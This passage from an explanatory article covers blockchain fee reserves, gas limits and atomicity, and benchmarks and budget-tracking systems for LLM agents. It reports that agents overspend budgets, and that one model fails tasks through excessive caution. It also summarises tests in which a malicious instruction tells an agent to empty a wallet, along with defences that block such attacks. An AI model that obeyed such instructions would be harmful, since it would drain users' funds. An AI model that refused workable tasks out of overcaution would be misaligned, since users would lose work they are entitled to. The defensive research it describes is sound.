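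One of Monad's examples uses a reserve of 1 MON. Alice has 100 MON and sends 99 of it with a fee of 0.1, which leaves 0.9. In the next block, she tries to send a transaction with a fee of 0.99, and nodes refuse it. In the block after that, she tries to send 0.8 MON with a fee of 0.1. Nodes accept it because she can afford the fee, but the payment reverts. She still loses the fee, which leaves her with 0.8 MON.

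The reserve therefore guarantees that validators get their fees but doesn't guarantee that Alice's payments go through. The reserve R_t in the first section also has to cover whatever the user still wants to do, and a protocol can't calculate that amount because it has only the transactions the user has signed.

### Tokens stranded without ETH

The most familiar example of failing to keep a reserve on Ethereum is spending the ETH needed for a later fee. MetaMask notes that users pay fees in each network's own currency, so moving any other token on Ethereum still requires ETH.

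Suppose an account holds 0.05 ETH and 500 dollar-backed tokens. Its owner sends 0.0495 ETH to a friend for a fee of 0.000252 ETH, leaving 0.000248 ETH. The owner then wants to move the tokens, which requires a gas limit of 65,000 at 12 gwei, or 0.00078 ETH. The account is worth about $500 but has too little ETH to cover a fee of a few dollars at most. The owner can't move the tokens until somebody sends the account more ETH or another account pays the fee through a sponsorship arrangement.

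Geth's cumulative check would have caught this if the owner had signed both transactions together, because their combined cost is 0.050532 ETH. The check can't catch the problem when the owner signs the token transfer afterwards. Monad's reserve might not help either, since a first payment may use the exception and empty the account.

The amount of ETH to reserve also depends on when the later transaction happens. *Gas and fees* explains that the base fee can rise by at most 12.5% per block. A user who wants to be certain of getting a transaction into one of the next ten blocks can therefore reserve 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, times today's base fee. Agents that pay for tokens and cloud servers rarely have such a firm limit on the cost of a later step.

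### When an inner call fails and the outer one succeeds

One contract often calls another, which may call a third. All of them draw on the transaction's gas. Since 2016, when Ethereum adopted a proposal called EIP-150, a contract has been able to pass on at most 63/64 of the gas it has left. It keeps the remaining 1/64 so that it can respond if the inner call uses up everything it receives.

Suppose an outer contract has 3,200,000 gas left when it makes a call (ignoring the small cost of the call itself). It must keep 50,000 and can pass on at most 3,150,000. The inner contract needs 3,160,000, and the outer contract will then need 22,100 to record that the job is done. The two steps together need 3,182,100, which is less than the 3,200,000 available, but the inner call still fails because its share is 10,000 short. The call would succeed only if the outer contract had about 3.21 million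 gas left when making it.

If the outer contract checks the result of the inner call, it can revert everything. If it ignores the result, it still has 50,000 gas, enough to record that the job is done, and Ethereum marks the whole transaction as successful. A dishonest service that submits transactions for users and chooses the gas limit can exploit this. It can set the limit just low enough for the user's inner call to fail while the outer contract marks the request as complete, so nobody can submit it again.

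After n nested calls, the innermost contract can have at most (63/64)ⁿ of the gas. That is 85% after ten calls and half after 44, before subtracting what the contracts in between have used. A transaction's total gas can therefore look sufficient but leave too little for the innermost contract.

### A payout that outgrew the block

GovernMental was an early Ethereum game that openly worked as a pyramid scheme. People sent it ETH, and the contract added them to a list. If nobody new joined for a set time, the last player won the jackpot. To pay out, the contract also had to clear the list, which used gas for every entry. Each transaction to join was valid and used little gas, but the list grew so long that clearing it would have taken more gas than a block allowed, so the winner couldn't collect, whatever fee they offered.

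If the payout needs a fixed amount f plus an amount a for each of n entries, and no transaction may use more than L, the contract can pay out only while

f + a × n ≤ L

Suppose a payout uses a fixed 100,000 gas (f) plus 5,000 gas for each player on the list (a), and the gas limit (L) is 15 million. The contract can pay out with up to 2,980 players on the list. The next player's deposit uses no more gas than anyone else's, but it makes the payout impossible by pushing it over the limit.

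In the inequality from the first section, R_t, the cost of finishing, was the term that grew. A running total of past spending would not have revealed the problem, because every player paid for their own transaction and the available gas resets with each block. The block limit restricts how fast the network as a whole can use gas, but it caps the total gas for a job that has to fit into one transaction.

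Programmers now avoid this by having the contract pay people in batches over several transactions, or by having each person withdraw their own share, so that no single step depends on the length of the list. Validators can also raise the block's gas limit over time, which might let a stuck contract run again. But Geth's newer code separately caps the gas of any one transaction, so a larger block doesn't necessarily help.

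### All or nothing

Operations are atomic if all of them take effect or none do. Everything inside one Ethereum transaction can be atomic, but separate transactions succeed or fail independently. This difference matters for a common pair of steps on an exchange, where a user must approve the exchange's contract to take their tokens before the contract can swap them.

Suppose the user sends the approval and the swap as separate transactions. The approval uses 50,000 gas, and the swap reverts after using 120,000 because the price has moved. The user has paid for 170,000 gas without swapping anything, and the exchange's contract still has permission to take the tokens. Cancelling that permission takes another transaction and another fee. If one transaction had contained both steps, the approval would have reverted along with the swap, and the user would have saved about 21,000 gas by paying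 the basic transaction charge only once. Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, recommends combining such steps for this saving, although having the approval revert when the swap fails is arguably worth more.

An ordinary Ethereum account could once make only one call per transaction, but EIP-7702 now lets it run the code of a contract that makes several. Some businesses that assemble blocks also accept bundles, which are groups of separate transactions that they agree to include together or not at all. They normally leave out a bundle that would fail, so its sender pays nothing. But the sender has to trust the business to honor the agreement, whereas every node enforces all-or-nothing execution within a single transaction.

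Solana, the blockchain that Lobstar Wilde used, lets one transaction carry several instructions, which share a compute budget. Suppose three instructions need 45%, 40% and 30% of that budget. Each would fit alone, but only 15% is left for the third. The transaction then fails, Solana undoes the first two instructions, and the sender still pays a fee. The arithmetic is the same as for the three transfers from one ETH, but on Ethereum the first two transfers still went through when the third failed.

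The sender can request a larger compute budget, up to a maximum that Solana sets. Solana calculates its optional priority fee from the amount requested, not the amount used, so a sender who pays the fee pays more for requesting too much. If the work needs more than the maximum, the sender has to split it into several transactions, and some may succeed while others fail.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

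Several agents drawing on one budget are like several transactions waiting on one balance. Geth's second comparison would work for them almost unchanged if something kept a single list of what they have spent and promised to spend. Another useful feature of gas is that the nodes meter it independently of the contract's code, so a contract can't lose count of its gas or report a wrong figure.

A main agent could also borrow the idea behind the 63/64 rule and keep back part of its token budget when it hands work to a sub-agent, but it would need to keep more than 1/64. With a budget of 640,000 tokens, that fraction would leave it 10,000, while a typical call in everyday coding work needs 136,000.

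Resource use is also much more predictable on a blockchain. Each operation uses a published amount of gas, which changes only when the network upgrades. One such upgrade has a large set of proposed changes (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025), so a gas limit that works today may be too low afterwards. A wallet can simulate a transaction first, and if nothing on the blockchain changes in the meantime, the real run will use the same amount of gas. An agent's resource use varies between attempts at the same task, and the agent can't find out how a supplier will reply to an email without sending it.

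A meter of this kind does not check whether a payment makes sense. Lobstar Wilde's transfer met every rule because the wallet held the 52 million tokens it sent.

Blockchains and agents differ most in what happens when the budget runs out. If a contract runs out of gas, the blockchain reverses its changes and keeps only the fee, so a hard limit can safely stop it at any point. An agent can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable flight, so its limit has to take effect while it still has enough money and tokens to finish booking the trip or cancel what it can.

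## How well do AI agents carry out multi-step blockchain transactions?

Strong models now complete most of the short blockchain jobs in published tests. However, these tests give little evidence about whether an agent can keep to a budget, because nearly all of them supply far more money than the job needs. Many failures occur because the agent misjudges how one transaction depends on another, or whether the job is possible.

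### Single actions and workflows on a copied chain

*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 107 tasks, using a private copy of BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that runs Ethereum-style contracts and charges fees in BNB. Of these tasks, 62 needed only one action, such as sending a token. The other 45 were workflows whose shortest solution took two to six steps, such as approving an exchange to take a token, swapping the token and depositing the proceeds. Each model attempted every task five times, with new amounts each time.

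For a single action, the model wrote one program without seeing any results. It typically earned 30 points if the transaction ran, 20 for calling the right contract, 20 for the right function and 30 for the right change in balances. In a workflow, the model made a plan, sent one step at a time and saw what happened, so it could look up balances or try again. It earned points only for reaching the right end state, and lost some for extra rounds:

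score = 100 × min(1, K_opt / K_act)

K_opt is the fewest steps needed to complete the workflow, and K_act is the number of rounds the model used, including lookups and failed attempts. A three-step workflow scores 75 points if the model needs four rounds and 50 if it needs six. The benchmark has nothing else like a budget besides this penalty for extra rounds and a cap on their number.

| Model | Single actions passed (of 62) | Workflows passed (of 45) | Average score, single actions | Average score, workflows |
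|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0 | 41.0 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 59.9 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.0 | 38.6 | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.0 | 11.0 | 58.2 | 47.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.8 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 52.6 |
| Devstral | 20.6 | 0.0 | 46.7 | 0.5 |

Success at single actions did not reliably predict success at workflows. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B each passed 28 single actions, but GPT-5.1 passed more than three times as many workflows. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed fewer single actions than Haiku but about three times as many workflows.

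### Why Haiku's results don't prove that steps pass and sequences fail

Haiku seems able to take each step but not to complete the sequence, though the two sets contain different actions and use different scoring rules. Thirteen of the single tasks are only requests for information, such as details of a token. None of the 20 models passed any of them, which suggests a problem with the tasks or their scoring. Sonnet passed 35 of the other 49 single tasks (71%).

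If each workflow consisted of three independent actions with a 71% success rate, Sonnet would complete about 36% of the workflows, or 16 of the 45, but it completed 41. Being able to see results and retry probably explains much of the difference, although the actions within workflows may also have been easier.

Haiku's workflow results also don't fit the published scoring rule. Thirteen passes can earn at most 1,300 points, but Haiku's average total was 2,367. Twelve other models also scored more than their passes allow, so either some workflows earned points without being counted as passes, or one set of figures is wrong. By average score, Haiku did equally well on single actions and workflows. It was clearly worse than Sonnet at workflows by both pass count and average score.

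Devstral scored zero for a simpler reason. Yang and colleagues report that it repeatedly made formatting errors in workflows, such as failing to import a software library, so we can infer little from its score about how well it plans.

### How the workflows broke

An agent could hardly run out of money. The test account started with 100 BNB, and the published examples involve swaps of 0.05 or 0.1 BNB. The software also restored the account before every task, so money wasted on pointless swaps would not reduce the balance for the next one.

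The case studies show how one step can interfere with the next. In a workflow that approves two tokens before using them, some models sent transactions with conflicting nonces, the numbers that fix the order of an account's transactions. This can happen when an agent asks for the next nonce twice before the network has processed the first transaction. If it receives 7 both times, only one of the two transactions can run.

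Models also misestimated gas for approvals sent back to back. For example, if an agent estimates gas for a swap before its approval has gone through, the simulated swap fails and the agent gets no usable estimate, even though the real sequence would work.

Other models didn't carry amounts from one step to the next. Someone who deposits two tokens in an exchange's pool receives a third token as a receipt, and can then lock up, or stake, that receipt to earn rewards. Suppose the agent's estimate is 100 receipt tokens but it receives 98.7. If it tries to stake 100, the transaction reverts. If it stakes 95 to be safe, the other 3.7 earn no rewards. It needs the figure from the deposit's record, just as Lobstar Wilde needed the record of its purchase.

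Yang and colleagues say that in most workflow failures by mid-ranking models, the model completed the early actions but not the last. In one example, the model swapped the money and made the deposit, then tried to stake the receipt in the wrong place. The attempt scored zero, but a real user would have paid the fees and would hold a deposit they didn't want on its own. Reversing it would take more transactions and more fees.

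Longer workflows weren't always harder. Across all the models, the pass rate was 59% on a six-step workflow that ends in staking and 56% on the three-step workflow with two approvals.

Some weaker models also confused units, reading "15% of my BNB" as 15 BNB. (The benchmark nearly hides this mistake, because 15% of a 100 BNB balance is 15 BNB.)

### Splitting one request into several transactions

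A user may not list the steps, so the agent first has to work out which transactions a request needs. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *INTENT2TX* with 29,921 single-step and 1,575 multi-step requests based on real Ethereum activity. To make the multi-step requests, they took transactions that one account had made in quick succession, described each as a request and joined the descriptions with words such as "and" or "then".

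The researchers tested 16 models on samples of these requests, with and without three similar examples. A step passed only if it closely matched the original transaction. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 1% of single-step requests without examples and 41% with them. On multi-step requests, the examples raised its score from 11% to 29%.

The 29% is an average over steps, not the share of requests that Opus completed. If every request had two steps, Opus could have scored 29% by completing 29% of requests and getting no steps right in the rest, or by getting one step right in 58% of requests and completing none.

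Close matching is also stricter than users need, since the original transaction may contain details missing from the request, such as an expiry time. When Pan and colleagues ran single-step answers on a copy of Ethereum, Opus with examples produced the right balance changes about 71% of the time. They did not test multi-step requests this way.

In one multi-step example, Opus had to send two tokens to the same address. It planned two transfers and got the first amount right, but in the second it shortened 15,107,747.49 SPELL to 15,107,747. Pan and colleagues describe this as small errors accumulating across steps. That seems wrong, because the first transfer contained no error and the second didn't depend on it. The example tests whether a model can divide a request into steps, but not whether it can carry a balance from one transaction to the next.

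### What newer models get wrong

Newer models do much better, though on different tasks. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 213 tasks involving NFTs, tokens that each represent a unique item. Some tasks were impossible or required the agent to ask the user a question, so the agent also had to recognize when not to act. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 202 of the 213 tasks.

GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell as feasible tasks got longer. It solved 57 of the 58 tasks whose reference solution used at most one transaction, 36 of the 40 that used two, and 9 of the 12 that used three or more. Two other models, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each solved 11 of those 12. The long tasks all used code from real deployed contracts, on which GPT-6.1 Sol was weaker in general, so they don't isolate the effect of length.

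Each task limited the agent's tool calls, transactions and gas. The gas limit can rarely have mattered, since the models averaged at most 70,000 gas per task and the published examples allow 3 million or more. The limit of 40 tool calls mattered for Gemma 4-31B, which ran out of calls in 16% of its runs. A reply in the wrong format used up a call without doing anything, and 57% of Gemma's replies were in the wrong format. Nothing suggests that Gemma lost count of its calls.

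In one failure, which closely resembles the trip in the first section, GLM-5.3 Flash had to approve a payment, buy a token and send it to someone, or do nothing if any part was impossible. It read that the price was 6,000 and the balance was 5,000, but failed to compare them and approved the payment. The approval succeeded because approving a payment doesn't check the balance, but the purchase then reverted. GLM cancelled the approval, granted it again, cancelled it again and reported that it had carried out none of the job.

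A transaction can also cost more than a user would expect from its safeguards. *DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) had two smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, design trading workflows from 75 written requests. With three ordinary prompt styles, each combination of model and prompt led to 14 to 19 trades that moved the market price against the user by more than 5%. Explicit instructions to make the workflow safe eliminated these trades in the test, but most of the resulting workflows still lacked something they needed.

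The usual protection is a slippage limit, which cancels a trade if it would return much less than the quoted amount. But the quote already includes the effect of the order itself. Suppose an exchange's pool holds 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, a dollar-backed token, so that one ETH costs 2,000 USDC. Many exchanges keep the product of the two amounts constant, so (ignoring fees) someone who sells 10 ETH receives

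200,000 × 10 / 110 = 18,182 USDC

The quote of 18,182 USDC is 9.1% less than the 20,000 USDC the ETH was worth at the starting price. A 1% slippage limit accepts the trade because it compares the result with that quote.

A 5% cap on price impact would block the sale only if the agent made it in one go. If the agent sells 1 ETH ten times and nobody else trades in between, each sale returns about 1% less than the price just before it, so every sale passes. The agent still receives 18,182 USDC in total. A check has to compare all ten sales with the price before the first to catch the loss.

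In NFTBench, Claude Opus 5.5 failed a task because it relied on stale information. The user wanted a token with at least one remaining use, for about 95 USDC. Opus confirmed that the token had one use left and approved the payment, but the seller then used the token. Opus simulated the purchase and completed it without checking the remaining uses again, so the user paid 95 USDC for a token with none left. The simulation couldn't have revealed the problem, because the purchase itself was valid.

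### Simulating a transaction before signing it

Simulation does help if something examines the result. *ChainClaw* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to OpenClaw, the framework that Lobstar Wilde ran on. The model proposes a transaction but has no access to the wallet's key. ChainClaw simulates the transaction and sends it back to the model if the result looks unsafe. Otherwise, a guard applies fixed rules, and a language model assesses the remaining risk. The user sees the expected result and estimated gas cost before a separate component signs the transaction.

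The researchers compared ChainClaw with three other agent frameworks on seven kinds of task, including a transfer, an approval followed by a swap, and a malicious instruction to empty the wallet. All four used the same language model. ChainClaw got full marks on every measure, while plain OpenClaw scored zero for safety on the malicious instruction. ChainClaw's safety score on that instruction also fell to zero when its guard was removed, and to 0.65 when simulation was removed.

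ChainClaw got full marks on seven kinds of task, so the test was too easy to find ChainClaw's limits. The test also stopped before sending any transaction to a blockchain, so it did not cover changes that can happen between a simulation and a real run.

Wei and colleagues don't describe a running limit on spending, so a series of payments could each look safe in simulation but together exceed the user's budget, like the three $90 purchases in the first section. ChainClaw's risk rules check for unusually frequent transactions, which might catch a sudden burst but not a few payments spread over a week. ChainClaw also stores a record of past transactions, so a developer could add a cumulative check without collecting new data.

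### Checks that run with the transaction

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) addresses the gap between simulation and execution. Its system also starts with a simulation, but then calculates the minimum acceptable result, which the wallet enforces in the same transaction as the trade. If the result falls short, the whole transaction reverts.

Before signing, the system tests two conditions:

loss ≤ 3% of the value traded away + $25

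loss so far + this loss ≤ $5,000

"Loss" means the value that leaves the wallet minus the value that comes in, excluding payments to approved recipients. Suppose the agent sells $10,000 of ETH and the simulation returns $9,950. The system allows the actual result to be 1% lower, so the wallet must receive at least $9,850.50. At that minimum, the loss would be $149.50, below the permitted $325. A solver program confirms that the conditions hold for any result at or above the minimum, even if prices are off by up to 0.5%. If the sale would bring in only $9,700, the transaction reverts.

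Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios. It prevented 131 of 140 attacks and allowed 117 of 120 legitimate jobs. In 50 of the attacks, something changed between the check and the execution, such as a token's owner raising its transfer fee. None of the 50 made the attacker any money, but a version that only simulated beforehand missed all of them. Ghosh designed both the system and the attacks, so these rates don't predict how well it would stop attacks designed by other people.

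He also had Claude Opus 5.5 review some of the transactions. In one type of attack, the attacker replaces a contract's code after the check. Opus approved two of five such transactions when it saw only the proposed calls. It approved all five when it also saw a simulation, which looked harmless because it ran before the attacker replaced the code.

The nine attacks that the system failed to prevent were slow drains, in which an agent makes 20 to 30 swaps that each lose about 1.8%. Every swap passes the first condition. The second condition, a cumulative check, limited the attacker to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without protection. This check resets each session, so an attacker who could return for ten sessions might take ten times as much.

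This budget limits losses but not spending. If a user wants to pay an approved supplier no more than $5,000 and the agent sends ten payments of $1,000, the system records no loss and allows them all. It also doesn't reserve funds for later steps. An agent could swap all its USDC for ETH at a fair price the day before a USDC invoice is due, and the only loss would be the trading cost. The system would have stopped a transfer like Lobstar Wilde's, but only because the recipient wasn't on the approved list.

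The budget can also prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work, because ordinary trading costs count as losses. In three of five simulated sessions of 40 legitimate transactions, the agent reached the $5,000 limit after 23 to 31 transactions. Ghosh suggests raising the limit in line with trading volume. The checks also add about 41,000 gas to a typical transaction, increasing its gas use by 46%, so an agent that reserves ETH for later fees has to allow for this extra gas.

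## Does showing an agent its remaining budget help?

Showing an agent its remaining budget usually helps. When software reports after each tool call how much the agent has used and how much is left, the agent tends to solve more tasks under the same limit. The gain can be large when the limit is tight. But agents sometimes exceed the limit even after reading a correct balance, and an agent that reads a wrong balance may stop long before it has to.

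### A line after every tool result

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a small add-on called Budget Tracker on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. The agent has one budget for searches and another for pages. After each tool result, ordinary software adds a line showing how much of each budget has been used and how much remains, so the count doesn't depend on the model's memory or arithmetic.

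The agent also gets instructions at the start on how to respond to the numbers:

| Budget left | Searches at a time | Pages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5, varied | Up to 2 or 3 |
| 30–70% | 2–3, precise | 1–2 |
| 10–30% | 1, tightly focused | At most 1 |
| Under 10% | 1 search or page in total, only if essential | (same allowance) |

The experiments therefore test the numbers and the advice together. Three models answered questions from three benchmarks, with up to 100 searches and 100 pages per question. The figures are average accuracy over three runs, without and with the tracker:

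| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

The gains range from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some are no larger than the variation between runs, and a 2.5-point gain on HLE-Search is five of its 200 questions. But scores rose in all nine comparisons, which would be unlikely if the tracker had no effect.

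The researchers also varied the limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

With a limit of 10 searches, the tracked agent matched the accuracy of an untracked agent with a limit of 100, at 31.3% lower cost. The untracked agent used only about 14 of its 100 searches, so the difference in actual use was much smaller than the difference in limits. The tracker helped the agent get more out of a small limit, but the tracked agent cost 31% more than an untracked one with the same limit of 10.

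The effect was much larger in a coding test where the limit was tighter. With a limit of 50 tool calls per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without the tracker and 55.4% with it, although it averaged about 46 calls either way. With a limit of 70, the figures were 63.0% and 70.0%. Much of the gain probably comes from the agent submitting what it has when it sees that few calls are left, instead of reaching the limit in the middle of a repair.

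It can't explain all the results, though. In a retail customer service test, the agent without the tracker averaged fewer than seven calls and did equally well with a limit of 30 or 50, so the limit wasn't holding it back. Adding the tracker still raised its success rate from 59.0% to 63.2% at a limit of 50.

### Stopping with most of the budget unspent

The search tests also showed that an agent can use too little of its budget. With a limit of 100 searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro without budget tracking did not run out on any of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions, yet it got 87% of them wrong. It stopped when it judged that it had an answer or was stuck.

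Whether that is a mistake depends on what another search is worth. BrowseComp gives no credit for unused searches, so an agent loses nothing there by continuing. A user who pays for each search might prefer the agent to stop. Budget Tracker tends to encourage agents to use their budget, since every update tells the agent to "make the best use of the available resources".

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried telling the agent, whenever it proposed an answer, that it still had budget left and should look at more sources. This improved accuracy at first but then levelled off, while agents that also had the tracker continued to improve.

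### Changing the plan as the budget falls

Their fuller system, BATS, builds the budget into how the agent plans and checks its work:

1. The agent sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, which can produce candidate answers, and narrow ones, which can confirm or rule out a candidate. It starts with the broad ones.
2. It keeps a branching checklist of what it has tried and what each step used. It explores more branches when the budget is large and fewer when it is small.
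3. When it proposes an answer, a separate call to the model checks each clue against the evidence.
4. If every clue fits, the system saves the answer. If a few remain unconfirmed and there is enough budget, the agent continues. If a clue contradicts the answer, or the budget is too small to rescue the current approach, the agent abandons it and tries another.
5. The system keeps making new attempts until a budget runs out, then has a model choose among the saved answers.

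With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent under the same limit. But it made about 100 calls and cost $1.10 per question, roughly 11 times as much as the plain agent. A fairer comparison lets the plain agent make repeated attempts and take the most common answer. On BrowseComp-ZH, that approach cost more than $0.50 per question to reach about 37%, while a version of BATS that stopped at its first confirmed answer reached that score for about $0.23.

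That version scored 18.7% on BrowseComp. It scored 15.4% without the checking step and 14.6% with neither planning nor checking, the same as the agent with only Budget Tracker. Checking seems to have contributed more than planning on this benchmark, though planning mattered more on the Chinese one.

### A search that narrows as money runs out

Li and colleagues object that BATS relies on the model to regulate itself. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, they move part of that job into a formula. Their system explores several lines of inquiry as branches of a tree:

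1. It picks a branch to extend, and the model takes one step, such as a search.
2. The same model then scores how much that step added. Li and colleagues ask about progress because models tend to be overconfident when they rate a whole line of reasoning.
3. The branch's new value is its old value plus this score, within fixed bounds. If the value is high enough, the model writes an answer. If the step added nothing, the model tries a different direction, and otherwise it goes deeper.
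4. If the tool calls run out, or the tokens nearly do, before there is any answer, the system makes the model answer from the most promising branch.

The budget enters in the first step. Let r be the smaller of the fractions left for tokens and tool calls. The chance of picking branch i, which has value V_i, is proportional to

V_i^(1/r)

Suppose one branch has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4:

| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of picking the better branch |
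|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

The system therefore explores widely at first and commits to its best branch as the budget runs down. Across four question-answering benchmarks, the open model GPT-OSS-20B gave an exactly matching answer 33.8% of the time with five tool calls. A baseline that made repeated attempts and took a majority vote reached 33.4% with 20 calls. These budgets exclude input tokens, so the dollar savings could be proportionally smaller than the fourfold reduction in calls.

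Li and colleagues tested their system with a budget of ten calls, adding its parts one at a time. The baseline scored 26.8%, a tree search that picked branches at random scored 21.5%, and a tree search guided by the scores reached 30.9%. Adding the budget rule completed the system and raised the result by 7.9 points to 38.8%. Part of that gain may come from favouring good branches more strongly, which a fixed exponent of 3 would also do.

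They also prove that the search will probably produce an answer if the budget is large enough. They assume that some path makes steady progress and reaches an answer within K steps, and that the system always has at least a chance p of extending that path. To keep the chance of failure below ε, it is enough to allow

(K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε)) / p

steps. For K = 5, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 165 steps, far more than the tested budgets would normally allow. The proof also guarantees only that there will be an answer, not that it will be correct.

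Tree search suits web research because an agent can return to an earlier point and search for something else. It suits purchases much less well, because an agent that books a non-refundable flight on one branch can't get the money back if it later prefers another branch.

### Twelve credits left and a 23-credit purchase

In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested agents that pay for each tool call. Each of the 765 tasks had a budget of 50 credits and a choice of tools priced randomly from 5 to 50 credits. An agent that overspent failed the task even if its answer was right.

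| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: over budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: over budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 65.5% | 19.1% | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| Prices and running total shown | 32.8% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| BATS with a hard limit | 0% | 53.0% | 0% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 0% | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% |

Showing prices and spending helped both models a lot, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on almost a third of tasks. In one of those tasks, the user wanted Google's cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent spent 38 credits on the cash flow data and read that it had 12 left. It then wrote that it would use those 12 credits to get the balance sheet, which cost 23. It finished 11 credits over budget.

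The agent had both figures it needed but didn't compare them. A check on cumulative spending would have blocked the second purchase, but by then the agent could no longer afford the balance sheet. To finish the job, it needed to reject the first purchase and look for a cheaper source.

GPT-5 nano overspent less with the display, but it solved only 48.5% of the tasks, while an extensive search found solutions within budget for about 82%. Overspending accounts for at most 12.4 points of that gap, so on at least 21% of tasks the agent stayed within budget but still failed. Liu, Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to excessive caution.

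### Checking a purchase against the whole plan

Their own system, INTENT, estimates the cost of finishing before it allows a purchase:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A small model invents a plausible successful result. The agent continues from there, with more invented results, until it reaches an answer. This reveals which calls it expects to make.
3. Another small model, trained on records of past calls, estimates each call's chance of giving the agent what it wants.
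4. INTENT divides each price by that chance. If a 10-credit call works half the time and the agent keeps retrying, it will cost 20 credits on average.
5. INTENT allows the call if the agent can afford it now and the whole plan passes the test below. Otherwise it blocks the call and shows the agent the expected costs, so that it can plan again.

The test is

γ × Σ(price / chance of success) ≤ budget left

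The sum estimates c_t + R_t, the cost of this step and all later steps. The researchers set γ to 0.5 because they consider the estimate pessimistic, since it assumes that an agent learns nothing from a failed call. As a result, INTENT can approve a plan whose estimated cost is up to twice the remaining budget. It never overspends, because it refuses any call that costs more than the remaining budget, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish.

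In the Google task, INTENT estimated that the 38-credit call had a 35% chance of success, for an expected cost of about 109 credits. Adding an 11-credit income statement brought the plan's expected cost to about 121. Even half of that is more than 50, so INTENT blocked the purchase. It also blocked a 7-credit alternative with a 2% chance of success. The agent then found cash flow data for 9 credits and had enough left for the income statement and the balance sheet, for a total of 43.

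An agent can override INTENT's reserve by repeating a refused call. If the agent proposes the same call immediately after a refusal, INTENT treats the call as necessary and allows it, provided the remaining budget covers it.

Looking ahead also contributed less than the design might suggest. With GPT-4.1 mini, the full system solved 63.8% of tasks, compared with 60.2% for a version that applied the test only to the next call. One reason may be that the tasks rarely involved a long sequence of paid calls to plan. Dividing average spending by the average price per call gives about 1.3 paid calls per task for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.6 for GPT-5 nano. INTENT used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as the agent without cost information, while BATS used 4.1 to 5.8 times as many.

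### Prices without probabilities

An agent that knows its remaining budget and how much of it a step would use also needs to know how likely the step is to help. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studied this with a game in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess immediately or look inside a box first, but each look shrinks the prize by a known fraction. The best strategy is to guess once the most likely box's probability is higher than the fraction of the prize that would remain after another look. If that box has a 60% chance, the agent should guess when a look would halve the prize, but look when it would shrink the prize by only 10%.

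Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it knew only the cost of looking, and in 94% when it also knew the probabilities. Some of that difference was inevitable, because nobody can reliably find the best strategy without the probabilities. But the model also needed to reason about them, since it followed the best strategy in only 20% of games when it had the probabilities but its reasoning was switched off.

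In real tasks the probabilities aren't known, so Ding and colleagues had to estimate them. In one test, the model could answer a factual question from memory or look up the answer. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. The researchers used past answers to correct the stated confidence, which reduced the gap to 3 points, and showed the model the corrected figure. Its average score, which counts correct answers and deducts for lookups, rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a file-reading test, the score rose from 0.229 to 0.240. Both gains from better estimates were far smaller than the gain in the game.

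A balance display shows an agent how much of its budget is left, but the agent still has to estimate how much the remaining work will use. Agents make that estimate poorly, which limits how much any such display can help.

### Countdowns in commercial models

Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a token count that some models automatically receive after each tool call. It might show that the conversation has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive this count. It measures the space left in the context window, so it helps an agent avoid running out of space but gives it little information about how much money it has spent.

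Developers can set a budget for a whole task on newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the model gets a running countdown and uses it to pace itself and finish cleanly. The countdown covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers. It counts each piece of text once, however often the model rereads it.

This makes the countdown a poor guide to cost. In the earlier 100-step example, the countdown would fall by only about 200,000 tokens while the model read 10.4 million.

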